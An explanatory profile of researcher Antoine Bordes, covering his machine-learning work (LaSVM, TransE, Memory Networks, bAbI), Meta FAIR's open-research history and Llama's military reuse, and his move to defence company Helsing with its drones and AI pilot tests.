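# Antoine Bordes on open AI research and military AI

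## Who is Antoine Bordes, and what did he contribute as a researcher?

Antoine Bordes is a French machine-learning researcher and the chief scientist of Helsing, a German defence company founded in 2021 that makes strike drones and AI software for military equipment. He joined from FAIR, the fundamental AI research lab that Meta, then Facebook, set up in 2013. His scientific reputation comes mostly from work between 2005 and 2017, first on training classifiers with very large data sets and later on neural networks that store facts and answer questions.

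Bordes took an engineering degree in physics at ESPCI in Paris, according to The Org's *Antoine Bordes*, and finished a doctorate in machine learning at Pierre and Marie Curie University, now part of Sorbonne University, in early 2010. His thesis presented new algorithms for training support vector machines, a kind of classifier, on very large data sets. ActuIA's *Antoine Bordes* lists a 2006 thesis grant and a 2012 thesis prize from the DGA, the French armament agency, and a 2011 prize from the French association for artificial intelligence. During his doctoral years, he collaborated with NEC Labs in Princeton, where Léon Bottou and Jason Weston worked. Weston later co-wrote most of Bordes's best-known papers.

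In 2010 Bordes was a postdoctoral researcher in the Montreal lab of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. He then worked for the CNRS, France's national research organisation, at the University of Technology of Compiègne, and joined Facebook in 2014, according to VideoLectures' *Antoine Bordes*. At FAIR, Facebook's AI research lab, he became director of the Paris branch and, for the last three of his nine years there, co-managing director of the whole lab, according to AI-Pulse's *Antoine Bordes*. On 15 March 2023 Helsing (2023) announced that he would lead its AI teams from Paris. In Bloomberg Law's *Meta Executive Joins European Defense Startup to Develop AI* (2023), he linked the move to the war in Ukraine. In January 2026 he received a Classic Paper Award from AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI, according to Helsing's *Latest News*.

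### Learning from large data sets in one pass

His first papers were about support vector machines (SVMs), which sort examples into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. An SVM treats each example as a point in space and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Only the points nearest the boundary or on the wrong side of it, called support vectors, determine where it runs, so deleting all the other examples would not move it. But nobody knows in advance which points will be support vectors, so the usual programs had to go over the data many times, which made them very slow on large data sets.

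Bordes, Ertekin and colleagues presented a faster method, LaSVM, in *Fast Kernel Classifiers with Online and Active Learning* (2005). LaSVM takes the examples one at a time. If a new example would change the boundary, LaSVM adds it to the support vectors. It then readjusts the weights of the support vectors it already holds and drops any that have become redundant. The remaining support vectors summarize all the earlier data, as Bottou explains in *Fast Kernel Learning Algorithms* (2007), so LaSVM needs to process most examples only once. After a single pass, it made about as few errors as programs that solved the full problem. A variant that chose examples close to the current boundary needed only a fraction of the labels.

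An anonymous reviewer of another paper asked why not just stop a standard program early. The LaSVM team tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With the best possible stopping point and a very large memory, the standard program LIBSVM was as fast as LaSVM, but with little memory LaSVM was much faster.

LaRank extended the approach to problems with many classes. In *Solving MultiClass Support Vector Machines with LaRank*, Bordes, Bottou and colleagues again reported error rates after one pass that were nearly as good as the final ones. The paper appeared at the 2007 International Conference on Machine Learning, where Bordes won the prize for best student paper. He also worked on SGD-QN, a version of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each example. Information about the curvature of the error can make each adjustment more accurate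 but is slow to compute, so SGD-QN updated it on a separate schedule. Each step then took hardly longer than an ordinary one. SGD-QN won the "Wild Track" of the first PASCAL Large Scale Learning Challenge in 2008, and Bordes, Bottou and Gallinari (2009) described it in *SGD-QN*. They later found a subtle flaw in the algorithm and published an erratum, "SGDQN is Less Careful than Expected".

### TransE: relations as arrows

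After his doctorate, Bordes changed subject. The CSAuthors bibliography *Antoine Bordes* lists *Learning Structured Embeddings of Knowledge Bases* among his 2011 papers. It was an early step in the work he is best known for among other researchers. A knowledge base, or knowledge graph, stores facts as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Freebase, a public knowledge base, held about 1.2 billion triples in 2013 and still had gaps everywhere. The aim was to fill such gaps automatically by learning an embedding for each entity, which is a list of numbers, so that related entities have numerically related embeddings.

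The 2011 method gave each relation two whole matrices of numbers. In 2013 Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, replaced them with a single vector. Their method, TransE, treats a relation as an arrow. Starting from the head of a triple, *h*, and following the arrow *r*, one should land near the tail, *t*:

h + r ≈ t

In an invented two-dimensional example, Paris is at (1, 2) and "capital of" is the arrow (2, 1). Paris plus the arrow gives (3, 3). If France is at (3, 3), the distance is 0 and (Paris, capital of, France) looks true. If Germany is at (5, 1), its distance from (3, 3) is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83, so (Paris, capital of, Germany) looks false.

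The program has to find such positions for itself. It starts from random vectors and repeatedly takes a true triple, then makes a false one by swapping either the head or the tail for a random entity. It compares the two with a margin loss:

loss = max(0, γ + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r, t′))

Here *d* is the distance, the primes mark the false triple, and γ is the margin, the amount by which the false triple's distance must exceed the true one's. With a margin of 1, the example gives 1 + 0 − 2.83, which is negative, so the loss is zero and the program leaves the vectors unchanged. If Germany were at (3.5, 3), only 0.5 away, the loss would be 0.5 and the program would adjust the vectors to widen the difference. The real method also keeps every entity vector at length 1, which the example ignores. Without that rule, the program could lower the loss by making all the vectors longer.

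To test TransE, the team removed the head or tail from true triples left out of training, ranked every entity as a possible replacement, and counted how often the right one came in the top ten. On FB15k, an extract from Freebase with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations, TransE scored 47.1%, against 44.1% for RESCAL, the best competing model. RESCAL used about 88 million parameters and TransE 0.8 million. On WN18, an extract from the dictionary database WordNet, TransE scored 89.2%, against 81.6% for the best competing model. TransE's score on FB15k clearly depended on the arrows, since it fell to 6.3% when the team set them all to zero.

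The most interesting result may be that TransE did better than the 2011 method, which is mathematically more flexible and can imitate TransE exactly if given one extra dimension. The 2011 method did worse even on triples from its own training set (35.5% against 42.7%). The team concluded that the more flexible model was too hard to train, and that a simple assumption that roughly fits the data can beat a flexible one that the training procedure cannot exploit. A NIPS reviewer called TransE "simple and effective", but asked why it wasn't compared with another new model, the Neural Tensor Model. The team explained in the published paper that the two models had appeared at the same time.

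The simplicity also has a price, which takes only a line or two of algebra to see. Take a symmetric relation such as "married to". If it holds from *h* to *t* it also holds from *t* to *h*, so

h + r = t and t + r = h.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives h + 2r = h, so r = 0 and h = t. A perfect fit would put both spouses at the same point, where the model could no longer distinguish them. The zero arrow is plainly a defect for marriages, although the TransE paper describes it as convenient because it lets siblings in a family tree sit close together.

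Relations with several right answers cause a similar problem. France has many cities, but "France + has city" is a single point, so TransE has to place both Lyon and Marseille near it, however different the other facts about them. The margin loss tolerates some imprecision, so the cities don't need to share exactly the same point, but the effect still shows in the scores. For one-to-many relations on FB15k, TransE ranked the right head in the top ten 65.7% of the time but the right tail only 19.7%. The other methods in that comparison did even worse on those tails, at 15% or less. Nearly three quarters of the relations in FB15k were not one-to-one, which left a lot of room for improvement.

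Other researchers soon built on TransE. TransH first projects entities onto a plane specific to the relation, so that Lyon and Marseille can coincide on the "has city" plane and stay apart elsewhere. TransR gives each relation its own space, as the survey *Social Network Fusion and Mining* (2018) describes. Yang (2014), in *Learning Multi-Relational Semantics Using Neural-Embedding Models*, found that multiplying vectors worked better than adding them in models of the same complexity. Bordes himself co-wrote *Combining Two And Three-Way Embeddings Models for Link Prediction in Knowledge Bases* (2015), which combined TransE-style pairwise scores with terms that take head, relation and tail together. *Leveraging Lexical Resources for Learning Entity Embeddings in Multi-Relational Data* (2016) described TransE's results as state of the art "until recently". TransE led the field for two or three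 years at most, but researchers used it as a simple baseline for much longer.

### Memory Networks and the bAbI tasks

TransE can judge a single fact. It cannot read a story and combine two of its sentences. That was the purpose of Memory Networks, which Weston, Sumit Chopra and Bordes introduced in 2014, the year Bordes joined Facebook. A memory network keeps what it has read in a separate store and looks things up there. It has four components, known by their initials:

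- I (input) turns each sentence into a vector.
- G (generalization) writes that vector into the memory.
- O (output) searches the memory for the sentences that bear on a question.
- R (response) turns what O has found into an answer.

In a three-sentence story, John is in the playground, John picks up a football, and Bob goes to the kitchen. The question is where the football is. The I component encodes the sentences, and G stores them in three slots. I then encodes the question, and O scores every slot against it. The best match is the sentence in which John picks up the football. O searches again, using the question and that sentence together, and finds the sentence that places John in the playground. R scores each word in the vocabulary against the question and the two sentences, and picks "playground".

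The story comes from bAbI, a set of 20 tests that Weston, Bordes and colleagues introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) to find out what such systems could and could not do. A small simulated world, like an old text adventure game, generates the stories, so the right answer is always known. Each test isolates one skill, such as chaining two facts, counting, handling negation, working out who "they" refers to, or finding a route between rooms. The team compared this to software testing, where a failed test should point to one fault. They used 1,000 questions per task for training and 1,000 for testing, and set the pass mark at 95%, a figure they called arbitrary. A person who can read the sentences could score 100%.

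The original Memory Network averaged 75% and passed 7 of the 20 tasks. Some failures surprised the researchers, such as its 47% score on yes/no questions, which was no better than chance. To answer "Is John in the playground?" a model must compare the question, the supporting fact and the answer together, but the original scoring function could compare them only in pairs, a limitation similar to TransE's. The team then let the network look up as many facts as it needed, gave it some information about word order and added a small neural network to the scoring function. These changes raised the average to 93% and the number of tasks passed to 16. Counting objects took 10,000 training examples, and listing them took 5,000. Even with 10,000 examples, the network still failed at positional reasoning (65%) and route finding (36%), because these tasks require searching through possibilities and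 it had no way to do that.

An LSTM, then the standard neural network for text, averaged 49% and passed none of the tasks, but the comparison favored the Memory Network, which had more information in training. The LSTM saw only questions and answers, while the Memory Network was also shown which sentences held the evidence. Such labels are rarely available for real text. Weston and colleagues acknowledged this, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed the requirement in *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015). Their network attends to all the stored sentences, using weights it learns from the answers alone. They noted that this memory was analogous to the attention mechanism that other researchers had recently built for a single sentence. Attention is now the central operation in large language models. Memory Networks belong to the same period and family of ideas, but they were not its only source,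 and Bordes did not co-write the end-to-end paper.

The bAbI tasks used a vocabulary of about 150 words, and a typical task had four characters and six places. Their creators wrote that a system could solve every task and still be far from general reasoning, and that only failure was really informative. Later work supports them. Memory-based networks had done well on bAbI, but existing designs did poorly when Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2020), in *MEMO*, gave them a test from neuroscience that requires linking distant facts. The MEMO network solved the new test and also matched the best bAbI results. Leading language models can now solve the bAbI tasks easily, and researchers use them for small, controlled experiments. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) re-examined twelve of the tasks, and *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025)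 still used the set while noting how narrow its language is.

### Booking a table

A useful assistant has to handle a whole conversation rather than a single question, so Bordes, Boureau and Weston (2016) applied the bAbI method to restaurant booking in *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog*. They chose this task because hand-written programs already did it well, which gave them a fair standard for judging systems that learn everything from example conversations.

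The simulated customer wants a type of food, a place, a price range and a table size. In the first task, the bot must ask for whatever is missing and then send the right query to a restaurant database. In the second, the customer changes their mind. In the third, the bot must offer the restaurants in order of rating until the customer accepts one. In the fourth, it must give a phone number or address, and the fifth task combines all of these. The bot picks each reply from a list of about 4,200. The team measured the share of replies that were right and the share of conversations in which every reply was right. They added two sets of real conversations, one between people and an automated booking system and the other between customers and the staff of an online concierge service.

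| Test | Replies correct | Whole conversations correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the database query | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Updating the query | 100% | 100% |
| Offering restaurants by rating | 74.9% | 2.0% |
| Giving phone number or address | 59.5% | 3.0% |
| Full simulated conversation | 96.1% | 49.4% |
| Real conversations with a booking system | 41.1% | 0% |
| Real concierge chats (right reply in the top ten) | 16.7% | 1.2% |

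These are the scores of an end-to-end Memory Network. In the fifth row, the bot got 96.1% of its replies right but made at least one error in half of its conversations. A full conversation contained about 18 replies from the bot. If errors fell at random, the chance of getting all 18 right would be 0.961 to the power of 18, or 48.9%, almost exactly what the team measured. In the third task, the errors were not random because the network never properly learned to sort by rating, so nearly every conversation failed at the same point.

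The network also handled new names poorly. When the test used restaurants, cities and cuisines that had not appeared in the training conversations, it completed none of the full conversations. The team added features that let it recognise a word as, say, a phone number or a type of cuisine by checking it against the database. This raised its score on the fourth task to 100% with both old and new names, but it still completed none of the full conversations with new names. A hand-written program scored 100% on all five simulated tasks. On real conversations with a booking system, the network did better, getting 41.1% of replies right against 33.3% for the team's 28 hand-written rules, but neither completed a conversation without a mistake.

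Bordes and colleagues concluded that learned systems were promising but not yet reliable enough for the job. That was true in 2016 but is now out of date. Current language models routinely write their own replies, query databases during a conversation and handle unfamiliar names.

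## What did he do for open AI research, and what became of it?

Bordes spent nine years at a lab that gave away most of what it made, but few of his public remarks on openness are easy to find. The fullest are in *Companies Must Invest in Research Unrelated to Their Product, Says Facebook Exec* (2019), a July interview with the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. Bordes, then a director of AI research at Facebook, said that companies miss new opportunities if they pay only for research tied to their products. He gave the example of robotics, where Facebook had no business but would be ready to enter early if it wanted one in a few years. He said of another project that nobody had to know what it was for, because it was "pure science", and that perhaps a startup would find a use for its open code.

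He also described a program that learned to translate without any translated sentences as examples. The world is organised much the same way everywhere, he said, with clouds in the sky and boats in the sea, so groups of related words should look alike in any two languages. The program uses these groups to make a crude translation, then translates it back and checks whether the result makes sense. FAIR had already published work of this kind. Facebook's 2018 account of the lab's first five years explained that one language's word embeddings can often be rotated to line up with another's, so that each word's nearest neighbour is its likely translation. FAIR released the method as MUSE, a free software library with 110 bilingual dictionaries.

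Bordes mentioned misuse only when discussing deepfakes, fake videos or recordings of real people. He said software that can make them can also identify them, "as a poison can sometimes be used to make an antidote". Because the software leaves digital traces that other programs can detect, he expected deepfakes to stop being an issue soon, but they remained one. A detector trained on one generator's traces can miss another's output, and forgers can switch generators.

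Six years later, at the Dubai AI Festival, he summed up FAIR's early work as "papers, university collaborations, establishing core principles", according to Prickett's *Intelligent Defense and the AI Revolution* (2025). He placed it in the first of three phases of recent AI, before the technology giants commercialised the field and every other industry followed. He was describing how the lab worked, not arguing that others should work that way. His statement on leaving Meta in March 2023, in Helsing's press release, did not mention open research.

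### How FAIR shared its work

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, founded FAIR and made openness its basic rule. Its researchers published early and often, and released code, data sets and tools "where possible", in Facebook's words. By 2020 the lab was publishing almost all of its work and releasing most of its code, according to TNW's *How Facebook's Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020).

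The tools probably reached more people than the papers. PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks, began with a handful of FAIR researchers. Facebook announced it in early 2017, and by late 2018 it was the second-fastest-growing open-source project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. fastText, which sorts text into categories, cut some training runs from several days to a few seconds. FAISS, from the Paris lab, finds similar items among billions of images or texts, and several database companies later built their products on it or used it as a model. Bordes's own contribution of this sort was bAbI, the reading tests described above, which FAIR added to ParlAI, a free collection of dialogue tests and data.

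The third channel was people. FAIR Paris recruited doctoral students through CIFRE, a French scheme dating from 1981 in which a company hires a student for three years and a public laboratory shares the supervision. The lab's researchers wrote papers with these students. Meta's *FAIR Paris* page lists a 2020 paper on generating short briefs for fact-checkers, which Bordes wrote with Angela Fan, then a doctoral student at the lab, and six others. The page also lists a paper that Fan wrote with Claire Gardent of the CNRS.

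### The Paris lab

Facebook opened FAIR Paris in June 2015 with a team of five. Gènéthique's *Artificial intelligence* (2015) reported that the lab's first head was Florent Perronnin, who came from Xerox's European research centre. Bordes was its director by January 2018.

Facebook's announcement of its Paris lab, quoted in Research Live's *Facebook opens Parisian AI centre*, credited France with "some of the best researchers in the world", and in 2018 Bordes gave the same reason for choosing Paris. LeCun told TNW more frankly that FAIR had first planned to open in London, but DeepMind, now part of Google, was already hiring there, while continental Europe was "completely open". The two explanations are compatible, since France trained many good researchers and had few ambitious industrial labs to employ them. Facebook's advantage did not last long, because Google announced its own Paris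 research centre in January 2018.

That same month Facebook promised the lab another €10 million by 2022, tripling its commitment, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Facebook investit 10 millions d'euros en France*. Facebook planned to increase the lab's researchers from 30 to 60, quadruple its doctoral students and give ten servers to French research institutes. Bordes presented the expansion as a contribution to the country in a statement quoted in Business Insider's *Facebook is planning to spend €10 million expanding its artificial intelligence centre*: "We believe in France's potential to be a leader in AI."

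The best count of what France gained from FAIR Paris comes from Asterès, a consultancy that Meta paid. Its *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to trace 123 people who had worked at the lab, 59 as researchers or engineers and 64 as doctoral students. Of the 42 students who had finished, 26 had left Meta, compared with only 9 of the 59 researchers and engineers. Most of the people who took their FAIR experience elsewhere were therefore former doctoral students.

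Asterès looked at where 32 of the leavers went:

| Destination | People |
|---|---|
| Mistral AI, the French maker of language models | 9 |
| Google DeepMind in Paris | 6 |
| Kyutai, a non-profit lab for open AI research | 3 |
| French public research | 3 |
| Elsewhere, including Apple, Microsoft and Helsing | 11 |

Two of Mistral's three founders came from FAIR Paris, as did its first employee and three of Kyutai's six founders. According to the study's summary, 93% of those who left the lab remain in Paris, but in the full text this figure includes people who still work for Meta. About 90% of those who had left Meta were still in France, which is almost as impressive. Asterès concedes that nobody can show that the lab caused these companies' success. Some of the same people would surely have done well elsewhere, though perhaps not in Paris.

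### Bordes and LLaMA

Prickett, who works for the data-storage company VAST Data, credits Bordes with leading 600 researchers "behind" Meta's open models, including LLaMA. LLaMA was Meta's first widely used large language model, and Asterès lists it among FAIR's main contributions. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023, less than three weeks before Helsing announced that it had hired Bordes. He was one of FAIR's two managing directors while its researchers built the model, so he deserves some of the credit for hiring them and funding their work. But he is not among the LLaMA paper's fourteen authors. Two of them, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, later founded Mistral with Arthur Mensch.

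The later Llama models have even less to do with him. According to LeCun, about 40 people, including Mark Zuckerberg, debated every week whether to release Llama 2 openly before Zuckerberg decided to do it. Meta released the model in July 2023, four months after Bordes's move. Bordes can claim credit for expanding the Paris lab and for helping to run FAIR from about 2020 to 2023.

Meta's release of OPT in May 2022 shows how the lab handled risk at the time. OPT was a family of language models meant to let outsiders study a technology that only a few companies could afford to build. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to request the largest, with 175 billion, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022). Joelle Pineau, the other managing director, publicly defended the release. She acknowledged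 "a non-zero risk in terms of harm" but said that refusing to release a model because it might be dangerous was "not a research mindset", according to Slator's *Meta open sources its latest large language model*. There is no record of whether Bordes agreed.

### Llama and the armies

Supporters of openness argue that sharing code and data lets other researchers rerun an experiment and find its mistakes. Meta's *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility* argued that this also speeds up the field. TransE is a small example, since other teams could test their methods on the same data and soon outperformed it. LeCun stressed recruitment, telling TNW that the best scientists will not join a lab where they "can't talk about what you do". Supporters also argue that a university that could never pay to train a large model can still examine and adapt one that somebody else has trained.

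The main objection to open release is that nobody can recall a model afterward. A company can switch off a customer's account, but it cannot delete copies from other people's computers. Meta gave LLaMA's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, they were on the message board 4chan for anyone to download.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters for military questions. Some of them were from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers called the result ChatBIT and intended it for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's terms banned military use, and the company called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised, but it had no way to stop it.

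The Chinese army probably gained little. The researchers had used only about 100,000 military dialogue records, which Pineau called a drop in the ocean, and Reuters did not establish that any unit had used ChatBIT. Keeping Llama closed would not have denied China such a tool for long, because China now has strong open models of its own. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (August 2026) described those from DeepSeek and Moonshot as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. The case mainly shows that a licence's ban on military use binds only those who choose to respect it.

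Until then, Meta's ban on military use had also covered the United States and its contractors. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence and national-security agencies could use Llama, along with companies such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It extended the permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta had now officially approved military use of a model that came out of an open research lab. Bordes had left about twenty months earlier and had no part in either decision, but by then he was building AI for armies himself.

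### FAIR after the reorganisation

The pressure on FAIR began before he left. In June 2022 Meta broke up its central AI organisation and moved most of the teams into its product groups. FAIR went to Reality Labs Research, part of the division that makes virtual-reality headsets. The announcement changed nothing else on paper. It kept the lab's commitment to "open science" and named Pineau, Bordes and LeCun as its leaders. According to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, thought the old structure had made it hard to turn machine learning into marketable products. He was not attacking FAIR's research, but his view showed that the company was leaning towards products.

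Pineau ran the lab from 2023 and announced her departure in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Within days, *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) contrasted the insiders' view with Meta's own description, "a new beginning". Later that year Meta put FAIR, its product teams and its data centres under Alexandr Wang, then 28, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's godfather of AI departs the company to form his own startup*. Meta also changed how FAIR published research, which annoyed members of the lab (Huang and Weinberg, *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*).

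LeCun left to found AMI Labs, and in 2026 he gave his account of what had gone wrong. He had asked Zuckerberg for a new group between FAIR and the Llama teams, so that FAIR could concentrate on ambitious long-term projects. Meta created one, called TBD Lab, but then pushed FAIR to contribute to it, which moved FAIR back towards short-term goals. LeCun also disliked the talk of being less open and restricting publication. He says he is not bitter, but he is not a neutral witness, because he now runs a company built on the research direction that Meta was neglecting. The reports from 2025 are nevertheless consistent with his account.

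A remark he made to TNW in 2020 may explain part of this. He said rivals were welcome to copy FAIR's work, because its value to Facebook came from putting it into services that billions of people already used. That reasoning makes sense when the research improves a news feed or a translation button, but much less when the model is the product and competitors charge for theirs.

Meta has since gone back and forth on openness. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called a clean break from Llama. By August Zuckerberg was again arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and Meta said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune. This is a narrower kind of openness than FAIR's,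 because people can run and modify a model with its weights, but without the papers, code and data they cannot see how it was made or repeat the work. FAIR still exists, and Rob Fergus leads its longer-term research within Meta's reorganised AI operation, according to AI Engineer's *FAIR, Meta*. Its best-known recent work includes Segment Anything, which picks out objects in images and video.

### Area 9

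Bordes now works under much greater secrecy. In July 2025 Helsing held its first press day, in Munich, and journalists had to leave their phones and computers in a secure room. He introduced Area 9, an internal incubator for speculative projects. Most of the reporters wanted to know more, but few of their questions could be answered on the record, according to Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025). Helsing did say that Area 9 would have 40 to 50 people by the end of the year, and that much of Helsing's work with Mistral was happening there. Area 9 reminded the Resilience Media reporter of Skunk Works, the secretive Lockheed unit that built spy planes.

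Area 9 has its own team, budget and objectives within Helsing. That is close to what Bordes recommended in 2019, that companies protect research from the demands of their current products. The other half of the FAIR model, letting outsiders see and reuse the results, is much harder to keep in a defence company, because an enemy who can read how a drone recognises a tank can look for ways to fool it. Helsing gives away some general-purpose software, such as Buffrs, a tool that helps programmers share the definitions of the messages their programs exchange, but its open code does not include Area 9's research.

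## Why did he join Helsing, and why does he say Europe needs its own defence AI?

Bordes became Helsing's vice-president for AI in March 2023, although some later accounts put the move in 2022. In Helsing's announcement (2023), he called leaving Meta a tough decision and said that, with a war going on in mainland Europe, he felt it was time. In Bloomberg's *Former Meta AI Executive Bordes Joins European Defense Tech Firm* (2023), he called the outbreak of war in Ukraine "a big driver" and said "we shouldn't take for granted that democracies are here to stay".

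He gave a more personal account in June 2026 to first-year students at École Polytechnique, the French military engineering school. Moving from an American company to a defence firm was "a huge leap", he said in École Polytechnique's *The use of AI in the military* (2026), because military questions had seemed very distant. He had asked himself how his technology would be used, as the engineers he interviews now do. Military questions were perhaps a little less distant than he remembered, since the French armament agency had given him a thesis grant twenty years earlier. He also had a reason unconnected with the war. According to Prickett, he said in Dubai in 2025 that AI was about to transform defence and healthcare.

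### From software to weapons

Gundbert Scherf, Torsten Reil and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in 2021 as a software company. When Bordes arrived, it supplied AI to established manufacturers such as Saab, Rheinmetall and Airbus. In 2024 it agreed to provide Ukraine with 4,000 HF-1 strike drones, which it produced with a Ukrainian company. That December it presented its own drone, the HX-2, but had no signed contracts for it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI Startup Helsing Is Now Making Attack Drones for Europe* (2024).

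The HX-2 is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle while its operator looks for a target and then destroys itself in the attack. It has a range of up to 100 kilometres. In 2025 Helsing also unveiled the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat jet that it hoped to fly in 2027. In October 2026 it added two air-defence missiles meant to bring down fast attack drones for under $100,000 a shot (Sprenger, 2026, *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia’s fast-flying Geran drones*).

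Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, controlled a Saab Gripen E fighter on three test flights, with a pilot on board who could take over. Centaur manoeuvred for a long-range fight and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D. Helsing trains such agents in simulators. Its head of air systems told Resilience Media that an AI pilot can accumulate a million flight hours in 72 hours, while an experienced human retires with about 5,000. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because an agent in a simulator can learn only from what the designers thought to include.

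In February 2025 Helsing and Mistral agreed to develop vision-language-action models together. These models turn camera images and written or spoken instructions into actions, so an operator could tell a drone in ordinary words what to look for. In Helsing's announcement (2025), Bordes said that robotics and AI would make military operations more efficient, reduce risks and speed up decisions. The companies named no product or date. Two of Mistral's founders had worked at FAIR Paris, as Bordes had.

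Investors have been quicker than armies to commit to Helsing. In July 2026 the company raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, up from roughly €12 billion a year before. In early 2025 it had announced 6,000 HX-2 drones for Ukraine, which the German government pays for. Germany also plans to give the drone to its own brigade in Lithuania from 2027. But its firm orders so far cover only the munitions it needs for testing, because parliament will not allow a larger purchase until the drone has qualified, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). In June, Stan's *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (2026) reported that Berlin was also preparing a €580 million contract for software to connect crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

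### Recognising a radar that keeps changing

Bordes used radar to explain to his Dubai audience what such AI does in a cockpit. A radar sends out pulses and detects their echoes. A fighter carries receivers that pick up these pulses, and the pilot needs to know what is sending them, since a radar that guides missiles is a far more urgent concern than one that directs airliners.

The older method looks the radar up in a library of known radars. The receiver measures the frequency of each pulse and the time until the next one, groups pulses that seem to come from one source, and compares the group with the library. Suppose the library contains a missile radar that transmits at 9.0 gigahertz and sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds. When the receiver picks up that pattern, it finds the entry and warns the pilot.

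An "agile" radar defeats the lookup by changing its signals. It might send one pulse at 8.7 gigahertz, the next at 9.2 and another at 9.05, with gaps of 800 and then 1,150 microseconds. None of these matches the library entry, and the receiver may register one radar as three. A neural network can examine the whole run of pulses. It has learned from many recordings which features stay the same, such as the range of frequencies the radar uses or the order in which it tends to use them. It then estimates how likely each type of radar is, and the display shows the pilot the most likely threat and its direction. The pilot can turn away or jam the radar.

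All this has to happen on the aircraft, because a link to the ground may be slow or jammed. Bordes spoke of algorithms "embedded in planes" that react instantly. The task is classification, like reading the handwritten digits on which he tested LaSVM, but here an enemy can change its signals to fool the classifier. The task also depends on good recordings, and Bordes said that poor data is very hard to make up for later. An enemy can leave some of its radar's settings unused until wartime, so that nobody has recordings of them.

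### The argument for European control

Radar recognition also shows why a country might want to control its own software. An air force that cannot retrain its classifier when the enemy changes its radars must wait for whoever can. Bordes's general argument, as he gave it at École Polytechnique, is short:

1. Other powers are developing military AI, and Europe "is not an island".
2. Europe cannot depend on countries that do not share its values.
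3. So Europeans must build, own and control such systems themselves.

He stated the first two steps himself, and the third comes from the school's summary of his talk. He added that he would be delighted if nobody ever used Helsing's autonomous systems, but said that "if you're not at the table, you're on the menu".

The first step in his argument is hard to dispute. Ukraine bought as many as 4.5 million small piloted drones in 2025, according to *Europe at the Deftech Crossroads*, a paper for the French institute Ifri (Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026). The American defence department has signed AI contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

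The second step is weaker than it sounds because it rules out only Russia and China, where no major European army was going to buy its targeting software. Europe's main foreign supplier is the United States, an ally, and Bordes told the students that Helsing trusts France, Germany, Britain "and their allies". To conclude that Europe needs its own defence AI, he must also assume that even a friendly supplier may withdraw its help or change its terms.

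Good evidence supports that premise. When Helsing presented the HX-2 in late 2024, European governments were preparing for the United States to stop supporting Ukraine. Many Ukrainian drones also rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that SpaceX does not offer the service in Russia, and that in September 2026 the Finnish president was still urging Elon Musk to extend coverage so that Ukraine could strike missile launchers there. The HX-2 does not use Starlink, and an industry source told Rozouvan that its users therefore have "complete control". The source spoke of "our end-users", so probably had a commercial interest, but the point about dependence is fair.

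### How European is Helsing?

In July 2025 Reil said that European Union investors owned 80% of Helsing. A year later Helsing (2026) said only that it remained "predominantly European-owned". Of the ten investors it named in its new funding round, eight are American, one is Canadian and one, Plural, is European. Dina (2026) remarked in *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation* that Helsing sells sovereignty to European governments while much of the money comes from elsewhere.

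The new investment reduces European ownership of Helsing by less than that list suggests. The new shares are worth $1.8 billion, or 10% of a company valued at $18 billion after the investment. If Europeans held 80% before, bought none of the new shares and sold none of their own, they would still hold 72%. The board is also European, though one member, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, works for the American investor General Catalyst. Its chairmen are Daniel Ek, the Swedish founder of Spotify, and Tom Enders, a former head of Airbus. Reil has ruled out selling Helsing to another company, but not listing it on the stock market.

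Chips and cloud services are a bigger problem. Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde describe Europe as "entirely dependent" on outsiders for digital platforms and infrastructure. That is a little overstated, since Europe has its own cloud companies, though they are much smaller than the American ones. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips used to train AI, and factories in Taiwan make the most advanced of them. Mistral trains its models on Nvidia chips, so its partnership with Helsing replaces an American model with a French one but still relies on American-designed chips. If Washington stopped exports, drones already fitted with chips would keep flying, but training the next version of their software would become harder.

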